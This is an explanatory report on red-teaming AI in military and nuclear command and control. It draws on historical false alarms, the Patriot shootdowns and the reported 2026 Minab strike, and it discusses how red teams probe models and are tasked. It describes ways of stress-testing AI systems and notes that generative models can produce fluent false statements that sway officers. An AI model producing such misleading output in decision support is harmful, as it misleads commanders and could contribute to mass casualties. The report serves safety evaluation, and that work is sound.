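# Red-teaming AI in military command and control to find catastrophic errors before deployment

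## Military command and control, AI and red-teaming

Command and control (C2) consists of the people, procedures and systems through which military commanders understand a situation, decide what to do and direct their forces. Armed forces have automated parts of it since the 1950s. They are now adding artificial intelligence to the software that warns of attack, sorts intelligence, ranks targets and proposes courses of action. Some of that software is part of the systems that control nuclear weapons or works alongside them. Red-teaming is one way to look for errors in this software before commanders depend on it. A group independent of the designers looks for ways the software can fail, or ways an enemy could make it fail.

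The nuclear part of C2, from early warning to the transmission of orders, is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. In the United States it consists of an estimated 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, point out that most of these systems also support conventional operations. NC3 has to meet what Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the "always/never rule": the weapons must always be usable when the President orders their use, and never otherwise.

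### From sensor to order

Hays follows the chain through a hypothetical first strike on the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rising missiles. Software separates that signal from background clutter and estimates where the missiles are heading, and operators check the result. Ground radars look for the same objects, because US practice calls for evidence from independent kinds of sensor. Officers hold a conference to assess the data. If the evidence grows stronger, they hold further conferences with the President, the Secretary of Defense and senior commanders to decide on a response. According to the Department of Defense, the President hears how likely nuclear weapons are to achieve the objective and what the diplomatic, strategic and legal implications would be, and may consult allies if the situation allows.

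To order a nuclear strike, the President picks from a set of options and authenticates the order with a code. The Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into a short encrypted message and sends it over several radio and satellite routes at once. Missile, submarine and bomber crews check that the message is genuine before they act on it. An intercontinental attack may leave 15 to 30 minutes for these steps, and a missile launched from a nearby submarine may leave only a few minutes.

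Everyone after the first step works from what the previous step passed on. The President hears a judgement that several layers of software and people have shaped, and does not see the infrared data itself. An early mistake can therefore reach the President even if everyone downstream follows the rules.

US doctrine divides the work into five functions, which already had the same names in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007). The table's definitions follow *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* by the retired general John Shanahan (2025). The last column lists uses of AI that analysts report or propose.

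| Function | What it covers | AI in use or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Predicting which parts will fail; scheduling logistics |
| Planning | Developing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Drafting and checking plans; choosing flight paths for cruise missiles |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events | Detecting launches; combining sensor data; finding military hardware in satellite images |
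| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on whether to use nuclear weapons | Modelling an adversary's reactions; suggesting courses of action |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute or terminate a strike, or to destroy or disable weapons | Verifying messages; rerouting traffic around jammed links |

The half-hour in the example consists of situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Force management and most planning happen over longer periods, though staffs can also adapt plans during a crisis.

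### Three technologies under one name

The oldest AI in the chain is rule-based software, which follows if/then statements written by programmers. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace which rule produced it. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that missile early-warning systems use such software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the finding. But the rules cover only the situations the programmers thought of.

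Machine-learning models, including trained classifiers, learn their behaviour from examples. Engineers give the model a large set of images or sensor readings with known answers, adjust its internal numbers until its answers match, and then run it on new data. Such models can find missile launchers in satellite pictures or flag anomalies in warning data. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, used them to pick out objects in surveillance data, and US forces used the Maven system in the 2026 war with Iran. Inspecting what such a model has learned is hard because, as Herbert Lin stresses in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, people generally cannot turn its internal numbers back into comprehensible rules. These models also tend to do worse when real conditions differ from the training examples, as they are likely to in a war.

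Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text. Analysts imagine them drafting plans, writing training scenarios or recommending military action, but they can also produce fluent false statements. Public reporting leaves it unclear whether nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems contain language models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which came out of a one-day unclassified workshop that February. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun, based on the US Strategic Command's stated plans and on projects that OpenAI and Anthropic run with the government's nuclear laboratories and agencies. This evidence is weak, because testing a model on nuclear questions in a laboratory is very different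 from installing it in a warning centre.

Shanahan worries more that text from a language model could reach nuclear planning indirectly. An analyst outside the nuclear enterprise might use a model for a routine assessment, which then feeds into a larger assessment used in nuclear planning, with no record of where the text came from. He wants officials to disclose any use of language models in work that supports nuclear options.

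Experts disagree about whether AI is already in NC3. Participants in the 2025 workshop broadly thought it was, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Shanahan, writing a few months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Much of the disagreement is probably about whether rule-based software counts as AI.

### Which uses look dangerous

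The workshop brought together 30 people from government, think tanks, universities and philanthropy, who ranked the parts of NC3 by how risky it would be to use AI in them. They ranked maintenance and force management lowest, with a consensus that AI posed little risk there and might even make the weapons safer. They also considered early warning a low-stakes use, thinking of rule-based software that merges streams of data. They saw benefits in communications and intelligence-gathering, such as verifying a sender's identity or combining reports from satellites and human sources. They were more uneasy about generative AI, because it could invent data that led to a wrong result or swayed the people reading it.

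Participants judged planning, targeting and decision support to be higher-risk. A planning model would need a great deal of data on geography, threats and the adversary's capabilities, and this data would have to be based on fact rather than theory. Within decision support, predictions of what an adversary will do caused particular concern, as there is no record of nuclear exchanges between states to check them against. Some participants hoped that AI would give leaders longer to decide, while others expected faster analysis to shorten that time by encouraging faster decisions. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, makes several of these dangers worse.

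The participants generally concluded that AI is most useful where stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can oversee the result, and most dangerous where those conditions don't hold. This is the judgement of one group on a single day, and the participants knew of no official US guidance or metrics to compare it with. They also spent little time on targeting.

The low rating for early warning is the most doubtful part, because the same workshop recorded concern about AI in real-time situational analysis, which is hard to separate from warning. In a table of illustrative risk levels, Hays rates monitoring the health of warning sensors as low-risk, but puts threat assessment by an opaque model that cuts into human decision time in the highest category. Hays also rates AI-assisted targeting as medium-risk, one level lower than the workshop did.

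These disagreements are easier to understand once the risk attaches to a use as well as to a model. Lin gives six conditions that make a use less risky:

- mistakes would have minor consequences;
- the commercial world is pursuing something similar, so experience exists;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can compare it with a clear ground truth;
- the rest of the system still works if the AI is switched off;
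- some independent mechanism can limit the worst consequences of a failure.

Lin does not think anyone can combine these into a single score, but the more of them hold, the stronger the case for the application. When a model selects targets, planners in peacetime can check its list line by line, but officers in battle may have to act on it at once, which makes the same model riskier. Keeping a human "in the loop" does not necessarily remove the risk. Lin imagines a fully automated chain from the sensors to a confident recommendation on the leader's desk. A human still decides, but has only the information the machine supplied.

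The type of model also matters. The workshop assessed a generative model differently from a rule-based one in the same role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) covers a second roundtable, held a year later with more than 60 participants. They described current models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes it hard to certify them as safe for general use. The resulting policy options include testing each use separately, with the operators as part of the test, and reviewing a tool again whenever it drifts from a supporting role towards a more sensitive one.

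### What counts as an error

A catastrophic error is a failure that could cause mass death, an attack on the wrong target on a large scale, or unintended escalation, including nuclear use. An unanticipated error is a failure that no requirement, hazard list or planned test had described. A false alarm from a single sensor could be catastrophic, but designers have always expected such alarms, which is why they want a second kind of sensor to agree. Many software faults are unanticipated but harmless. Red teams in this field look for errors that are both catastrophic and unanticipated. An error still counts as unanticipated if an engineer privately worried about it but nobody recorded it in a requirement, hazard list or planned test.

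The simplest failure is a wrong output, such as a classifier labeling a fuel truck as a missile launcher. The fault lies in one component, and a test with known answers has a fair chance of exposing it.

A wrong design assumption is harder to find because every component may be behaving correctly. In November 1979, a training tape running on an operational US warning computer caused a false alarm. A realistic training tape contains the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so software that processed it correctly would indicate an attack. The mistake was assuming that all the computer's input came from the sensors. Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have reached the same false conclusion. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because catching the error required someone who could look outside the data.

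Parts that each work as specified can also interact harmfully. Hays mentions communications software that cuts out key decision-makers when it reroutes messages. In an invented example, a routing program is required to use the fastest surviving link, and a conferencing program is required to start as soon as enough officials are connected. Both meet their requirements, but together they could open a missile-attack conference without the one officer who knows that a sensor is faulty, and the engineers responsible for each program would find no bug.

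The parts do not have to belong to the same system, or even the same country. In another of Lin's examples, no AI is involved in nuclear command, but one has authority to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. It carries out the attacks correctly, but the other side also relies on those satellites for its nuclear forces and takes their loss as a strategic threat.

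### Red-teaming and ordinary testing

Test and evaluation (T&E), the formal process by which a military checks a system before and after fielding, normally starts from requirements. If warning software must identify a given share of launches within a given time, testers simulate launches and count how many it identifies in time. A pass shows that the system meets its requirements, but shows much less about errors the requirements don't cover, which testers will find only by luck. A red team starts from the harm and works out what would have to happen to cause it.

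"Red-teaming" refers to three different activities. The first is the critique of plans, in which people who had no part in a plan or design argue against it, often from the enemy's point of view (in war games, red is the enemy and blue is one's own side). They need documents and access to the designers, but not a working system. They can challenge the requirements, which ordinary testing takes as given. Before 1979, such a critic might have asked how the warning computer would tell an exercise from an attack.

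In a simulated attack, the red team plays the enemy against the real system or a realistic copy. The blue team, made up of people who design, operate or defend the system, tries to keep it working. The red team changes course when something fails, whereas a requirements test follows a script. Because the exercise includes operators and procedures as well as software, it can reveal harmful interactions among them. But a team imitating an enemy looks mostly for hostile causes, so it can miss failures like the one in 1979, when nobody attacked the computer.

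Probing AI models is the newest of the three. Testers choose inputs to bring out false, harmful or erratic answers from a model. They search for the worst cases, however rare, whereas an ordinary accuracy test measures how a model does on a representative sample. Probing is good at finding wrong outputs, but testers who have only the model learn little about what a tired officer would do with a bad answer.

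Writers who call for red-teaming in nuclear command often don't say which kind they mean. Hays lists red-team exercises, adversarial stress testing and continuous verification as means of independent audit. Shanahan asks for "rigorous red teaming" of the indirect ways AI could influence nuclear decisions, including through systems outside NC3. Probing a model is not enough for this, because the influence Shanahan fears runs through several systems and the people who pass information between them.

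## How catastrophic errors have arisen in warning and command systems

The November 1979 false alarm at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) is better documented publicly than most failures in nuclear command because Congress investigated it and officials later released some of the documents. NORAD was a US-Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers received data from satellites and radars around the world and sent warnings to other command posts. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the headquarters had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. The system was five years late. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also made NORAD use standard military computers with too little capacity, so 49 warning requirements were postponed.

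### Test data on the live system, 1979

On 9 November, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, without him on board. A military assistant woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report about 250 missiles, then called back with a figure of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when he was told in a third call that the other warning systems showed no launches. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, quotes this account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, then on the White House staff.

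According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the officers who stopped the alert reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations, and neither showed an attack. Accounts differ on how soon they were sure. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) says satellite data had not confirmed the attack after six minutes. NORAD's briefers told Senator Gary Hart that officers had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the outset, though NORAD had an interest in giving the calmer account. But according to another National Security Archive posting, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway".

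The NORAD false alarm occurred while staff were testing the warning computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the software's output somehow reached the live displays. Most retellings blame someone who loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Four months after the alarm, the command still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

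The failed assumption was that staff could safely test software on the operational computers. Some people at NORAD had doubted this and asked for a separate test computer, but they did not get the money. After the alarm, the Air Force obtained approval for an offsite test centre in under two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18, and spent $16 million on it. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur. Because the test computers had no electrical connection to the live ones, the remedy did not depend on finding the exact fault.

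### A failed chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip failed in the equipment that assembled these messages, and twos began to replace some of the zeros at random. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and after that the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

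Senators Hart and Goldwater's report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), found that command posts rejected the false attack data in 1980 within minutes for three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. SAC and the Pentagon could check the sensors because some sent them data directly as well as through NORAD. The other two checks worked only because the fault was random. They would have been little use in 1979, when the false data came from software written to resemble an attack.

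The response to the false alarm caused further problems. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior people, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also triggers preparations to survive an attack, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

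Chips fail all the time. The mistake in the design was to let a line test share the format of an attack warning. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the attack that their own equipment was reporting. GAO and the two senators describe the main changes:

- the line test became a message about the state of the line, with no missile numbers in it;
- new software checked that each outgoing warning matched the data that had gone into it;
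- a new display showed NORAD what the other command posts were receiving, and NORAD's commander now released all warnings;
- SAC's duty officers had to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

These changes also worked without a full diagnosis. In July, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again, and warned that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. In 1985, GAO told Congress that false events had continued and that computers at NORAD and other commands still processed data differently.

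### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 came at a worse time politically. From 1981 the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov (National Security Archive, 2018), who was leading the country by 1983.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new and had faults. Ground radars, which could detect a missile only later in its flight, found nothing. This account comes from David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which relies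 heavily on Petrov's memories.

Sunlight reflected off high clouds had resembled the heat of rocket engines. To guard against reflections, the designers had chosen orbits from which the satellites saw American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space rather than the bright Earth, as Pavel Podvig explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). That night the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up so that reflected sunlight reached the satellite anyway. The Soviet Union later added a cross-check with a satellite in a different orbit.

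Petrov's main argument was about American strategy, not the sensor. It would not have helped him recognize a false alarm of several hundred missiles, and it could have led an officer to dismiss a real attack by only a few.

### Patriot shootings, 2003

The Patriot air-defence system gives its crews little time to act. Its software classifies objects on radar partly by how they fly, and it can fire interceptors with or without an operator's command. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

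The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes of the first accident. The designers had made the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles broad enough to cover types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Training had taught the battery's crew to react quickly and trust the system, and they had about a minute to decide.

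A year later the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined both accidents in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With some 60 Patriot units operating, friendly aircraft appeared on their radars perhaps millions of times, so even a very rare mistake was likely to occur at least once. An accuracy test on a few hundred tracks would have provided almost no evidence about errors this rare. The board noted that training exercises had repeatedly exposed the identification system's poor performance, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control.

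In the second accident, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false ballistic-missile track appeared while the launchers were on standby. An officer ordered them to "ready", meaning to prepare them for a possible launch, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. Each setting made sense to the people who had chosen it, but together the settings removed the decision whether to fire, which the officer still expected to make.

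### The school in Minab, 2026

The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is the only case here that involves recent AI, and the least settled. Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school at about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, 123 of them children, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe this was a war crime. Other death counts range from 156 to 182. US officials have confirmed American involvement to reporters, but the Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings.

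The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in about a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The role of language models is less clear. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and works with Maven to identify points of interest. In the attack on the school in Minab, a chatbot apparently did not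 play a decisive role, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*.

Most reporters trace the Minab school strike to an old record. Reuters (2026) reported in March that outdated targeting data might be responsible. Data from the Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly still showed the building as part of a military base. Senator Tim Kaine wrote in a July letter (Kaine's office, 2026) that an analyst had reportedly questioned this as early as 2019. The Decoder reported that the military also missed a note that the site was a school. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency".

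People involved in the internal review who spoke to Bloomberg gave Maven a larger role. According to EconoTimes' summary of their account, Maven included the mislabelled site among its recommended targets, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. After staff cuts and decisions that changed their role, specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Some headlines go further, such as International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), but that article's own summary lists reliance on Maven as one of three contributing factors, along with old intelligence and reduced staffing.

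Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The published evidence can't settle the matter, because almost all of it comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer to blame a machine or another office. In March, Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had a role, citing the investigation. Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, but an official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the failures "went back years" and needed further study. On 19 May its commander said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until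 after the midterm elections. On 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, the Pentagon still had not released them.

If the press accounts are right, Maven took in a record that listed the building as military and proposed it as a target, so it may have worked as specified. Planners without AI could have made the same mistake from the same record, which was wrong long before the war. But the software could have changed the scale of the problem. EconoTimes reports that Maven cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, which leaves people less time to check each entry. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such incidents often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

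No official account of any correction exists yet. Some targeting experts hope for an automatic comparison with public maps to flag anomalies for a person to review. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. By November, Palantir was emphasising civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

### Are such accidents inevitable?

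The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce accidents however well people run them. These systems have complex interactions and are tightly coupled. Complex interactions are those in which parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop and think. When a system has both properties, small faults will sometimes combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds new parts and interactions.

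Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied the argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases shows how a backup can become a hazard. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, to report whether a sudden silence from the base meant an attack or a broken line. In January 1968 a B-52 on that duty crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, the crash could have looked like an attack. Sagan also doubts that organisations learn much from near misses, because officials blame a cheap chip or a careless individual and leave the design unchanged. The outcome in 1979 and 1980 was partly luck, since a Soviet missile test at the same moment, or a political crisis, could have made officers more nervous.

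Researchers at Berkeley replied to Perrow with studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which on his account should have had many accidents but did not. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini set out the case in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). These "high-reliability" organisations give safety priority, duplicate people and equipment, train constantly and treat small errors as warnings. In an emergency, they also let authority pass to whoever knows most, so a junior sailor can stop flight operations on a carrier.

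The nuclear false alarms give this reply some support. People caught all three, and data from independent sensors supported their judgement. American crews were also well practised. Hart and Goldwater report that from January 1979 to June 1980 the crews held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the final stage, which would have brought in the President.

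NORAD was worse at learning from its errors. Its spokesmen thought its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but it kept no records of this before June 1980. In March 1980 its commander wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the 1979 alarm. Less than three months later there were more false warnings, which had a different cause. Petrov's case is also weak evidence for a reliable organisation, because it depended on one officer's doubts. By Petrov's account, the army responded by reprimanding him for incomplete paperwork.

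The June 1980 false alert fits Perrow's theory best. A device for checking the lines produced a false warning of an attack, and a meeting called to end the alert led to the launch of an aircraft. The other American cases fit less well because someone had foreseen part of the problem, and calling them unforeseeable would excuse too many people. NORAD staff had asked for a separate test computer, Patriot exercises had exposed the identification failures, and an analyst had reportedly questioned the Minab record years earlier.

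Coupling explains more of the difference in outcomes. NORAD's officers had several minutes and a second source of data, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute and poor communications. Minab complicates this explanation because Kaine's letter describes preselected target lists, which someone could have checked before the war. If the reports of ignored alerts are right, people had time to check the lists but chose to move quickly.

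Opponents' systems can also be coupled to each other. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and set off a chain reaction, and an official would not rule it out. Automation could speed up such a chain reaction. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* compares it to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9% in five minutes. Human investors made the fall worse by selling too. Exchanges now halt trading in a stock whose price moves too fast, but according to the article, no central authority can halt a battle.

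These cases can't decide between the two theories, because a record of near misses does not refute a theory that predicts rare disasters, and the Berkeley group picked organisations with good records. A red team can still apply both theories by suspecting the safeguards and reading any log of small failures.

### Errors a red team should look for

The cases suggest several classes of error:

- Valid data in the wrong place. The team should ask what, apart from their content, marks exercise data as an exercise.
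- Harmless messages that one fault can turn into dangerous ones, such as a line test in the format of a warning.
- Innocent things that meet the criteria for a threat. The team should multiply the error rate by the number of times the system will face the situation in a war, as the Defense Science Board did for Patriot.
- Old facts that software presents as current, and warnings about their age that a hurried user can dismiss.
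- Checks that share a source. Three reviewers who consult one database will agree with each other even if it is wrong.
- Safeguards that trigger something else, and combinations of modes that take a decision away from the person who expects to make it.
- Known problems that nobody owns. Refused budget requests, exercise reports and analysts' old objections are a cheap place to start.

In June 1980, the controllers quickly recognised that the data were false, but an "air of confusion" followed while they searched for the source. Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray or erroneous data. An enemy might create that situation on purpose, and a crew that has just dismissed several false alarms may be slow to believe the next warning.

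## How a red team is tasked and who must act on its findings

Someone had noticed the weakness before both the 1979 false alarm and the Patriot shootings, but nobody fixed it in time. A red team's findings can also go without action until it is too late. That risk depends partly on the tasking order, the instruction that starts the team's work. The order sets what question the team must answer, when it starts, what it may see, how independent it is and what it may do to the system. It also determines who gets the report and whether that person can stop the deployment.

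### Writing the order

Suppose a command is buying software that ranks targets from intelligence records. If the command asks its red team whether an enemy could fool the software's image classifier, the team will work on camouflage and decoys and probably miss an out-of-date record like the one reported at Minab. If the command asks how the software could lead it to strike a school, the team has to find out how old the records are, which warnings users can dismiss and how many people still check the list. But a small team could work on a question that broad for a year. The best compromise is probably an order that names the harm, leaves the cause open and sets a date for the report.

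When a red team starts work matters as much as what it is asked to find. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) divides the life of an AI system into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. A team that starts at inception can ask whether the command needs AI for the job at all, and can press its sponsors to write down what the system must never do. During design it can still argue for a warning that users cannot dismiss. By deployment the developer has a signed contract and a finished interface, so adding that warning would cause delay and extra cost. But a team that starts early can offer only arguments until there is a model to probe, so it needs to come in at least twice, once at the start and again when the model exists.

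A red team with access only to the model can collect wrong answers, but it needs the intelligence records to discover that some are ten years old, and time with the operators to discover that they click through the warnings. Secrecy makes such access hard to arrange. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) asks whether even the Pentagon's own test office needs more secure workspace to oversee classified programmes. A commercial supplier may also decline to show how it trained the model, so the team has to guess what the training data lacked.

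The Joint Chiefs of Staff's nonbinding 2016 note *Command Red Team* (Joint Doctrine Note 1-16) recommends that red teams be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*. Even when both groups study the same problem, different people should approve their work. In the example, the intelligence staff keep the records that the software ranks. If their chief also approves the red team's report, the chief may cut a passage about stale records. Yet *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) reports that US red teams sit mostly inside intelligence sections. The US Air Force has much stricter independence rules for people who check nuclear weapon software. A separate office also doesn't help if the team takes all its facts from the database it is supposed to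 question.

The rules of engagement state which equipment the team may touch, which methods it may use, whether the operators know about the test and when it must stop. The 1979 alarm is a good reason to keep simulated attacks off live warning computers, but a copy can lack the fault the team needs to find. NORAD used the operational computers themselves to reproduce its false warning of June 1980. Telling operators about a test also makes it less realistic, because officers who expect a false alarm will be better at spotting one.

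If the report goes to the programme manager, who has a delivery date to meet, it will probably lead to a list of small repairs. The commander who will use the software has more to lose if it fails, but may also be impatient to have it. An order can require the recipient to answer the report in writing, or to hold the system back until someone outside the programme agrees to its release, but no such rule covered the findings of Central Command's red team.

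### Central Command, 2012–2013

Central Command directs US operations in the Middle East and, in 2013, also directed the war in Afghanistan. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) recalls serving on its in-house red team, whose job was to expose flawed logic before it became part of war plans. The command's plans in 2013 relied on the assumptions that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from retaking control after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse.

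The team disputed both assumptions. The planners accepted that events could turn out differently but did little about it. Formal contingency plans required an explicit order, and nobody had issued one. The planners had no incentive to complicate their work, and no rule required them to show decision-makers the alternatives. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

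A former member picked these two examples, and they don't show how often the team was wrong. A commander who had to rework a plan after every objection would want to know that. Even so, the failure Gerber describes doesn't depend on the team being right. The team had access and enough independence to contradict the command, but no procedure forced someone senior to choose between its view and the planners'.

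Gerber proposes borrowing a procedure from the intelligence agencies, whose rules since 2015 have required analysts to identify core assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they set those alternatives aside. For war plans, the red team's findings would have to reach the commander, and planners would have to write down their reasons for rejecting any of them. The commander could still go ahead with the plan, but the written reasons would let the next red team check whether the answer to an old objection still held.

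Planners worry that constant challenge slows the work and sours relations, and some think wargames already do the red team's job. Gerber replies that a wargame tests a plan against enemy moves, so a plan can do well in one while relying on a partner army that will not fight. The reply about delay is that a false assumption does less harm if it is found in the briefing room than on the battlefield. That is true when the team finds something, but when it doesn't, the command has lost time and gained only some reassurance.

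This kind of red-teaming has since declined in the US military. The Army founded a school for it in 2004, after the planning failures in Iraq. Oren writes that the Army withdrew the school's funding in October 2021 and moved the $2.5 million to other priorities. According to Gerber, many commands kept "red cells" that imitate an adversary but gave up standing teams that questioned the command's own reasoning. In September 2024 an Army database listed 235 red-team positions across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve, and Oren says trained people are scarce. The Army's main planning manual, at more than 400 pages, mentions red-teaming 10 times, and its Marine Corps counterpart mentions it 61 times. Counting mentions is a crude measure, and both writers advocate the practice. The decline is also uneven, since the Navy is developing a new organisation called the Navy Red Enterprise.

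The red teams that survived are the least likely to find a wrong design assumption. A red cell that plays the enemy can show that a decoy fools the target-ranking software, but it has no particular reason to ask why the command trusts the records.

### Testing the model or the idea behind it

AI companies use "red-teaming" even more narrowly, to mean testing models they have already built. Majumdar and colleagues argue that this misses the original purpose, which was to challenge a proposal before anyone committed to it. They also object that testers concentrate on the model, when many failures come from how models, users and surroundings affect one another. In the target-ranking example, testers might get a language model to produce hundreds of false statements without noticing that its summaries leave out the date of the underlying record.

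The paper argues from the history of red-teaming and from systems theory. It does not compare two teams working on the same system, and it concedes that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI. The accidents in warning and command systems support its argument better than its own evidence does. A red team that tested only the software's answers would have had little chance of finding the stray test data of 1979 or the old record that reportedly led to the Minab strike.

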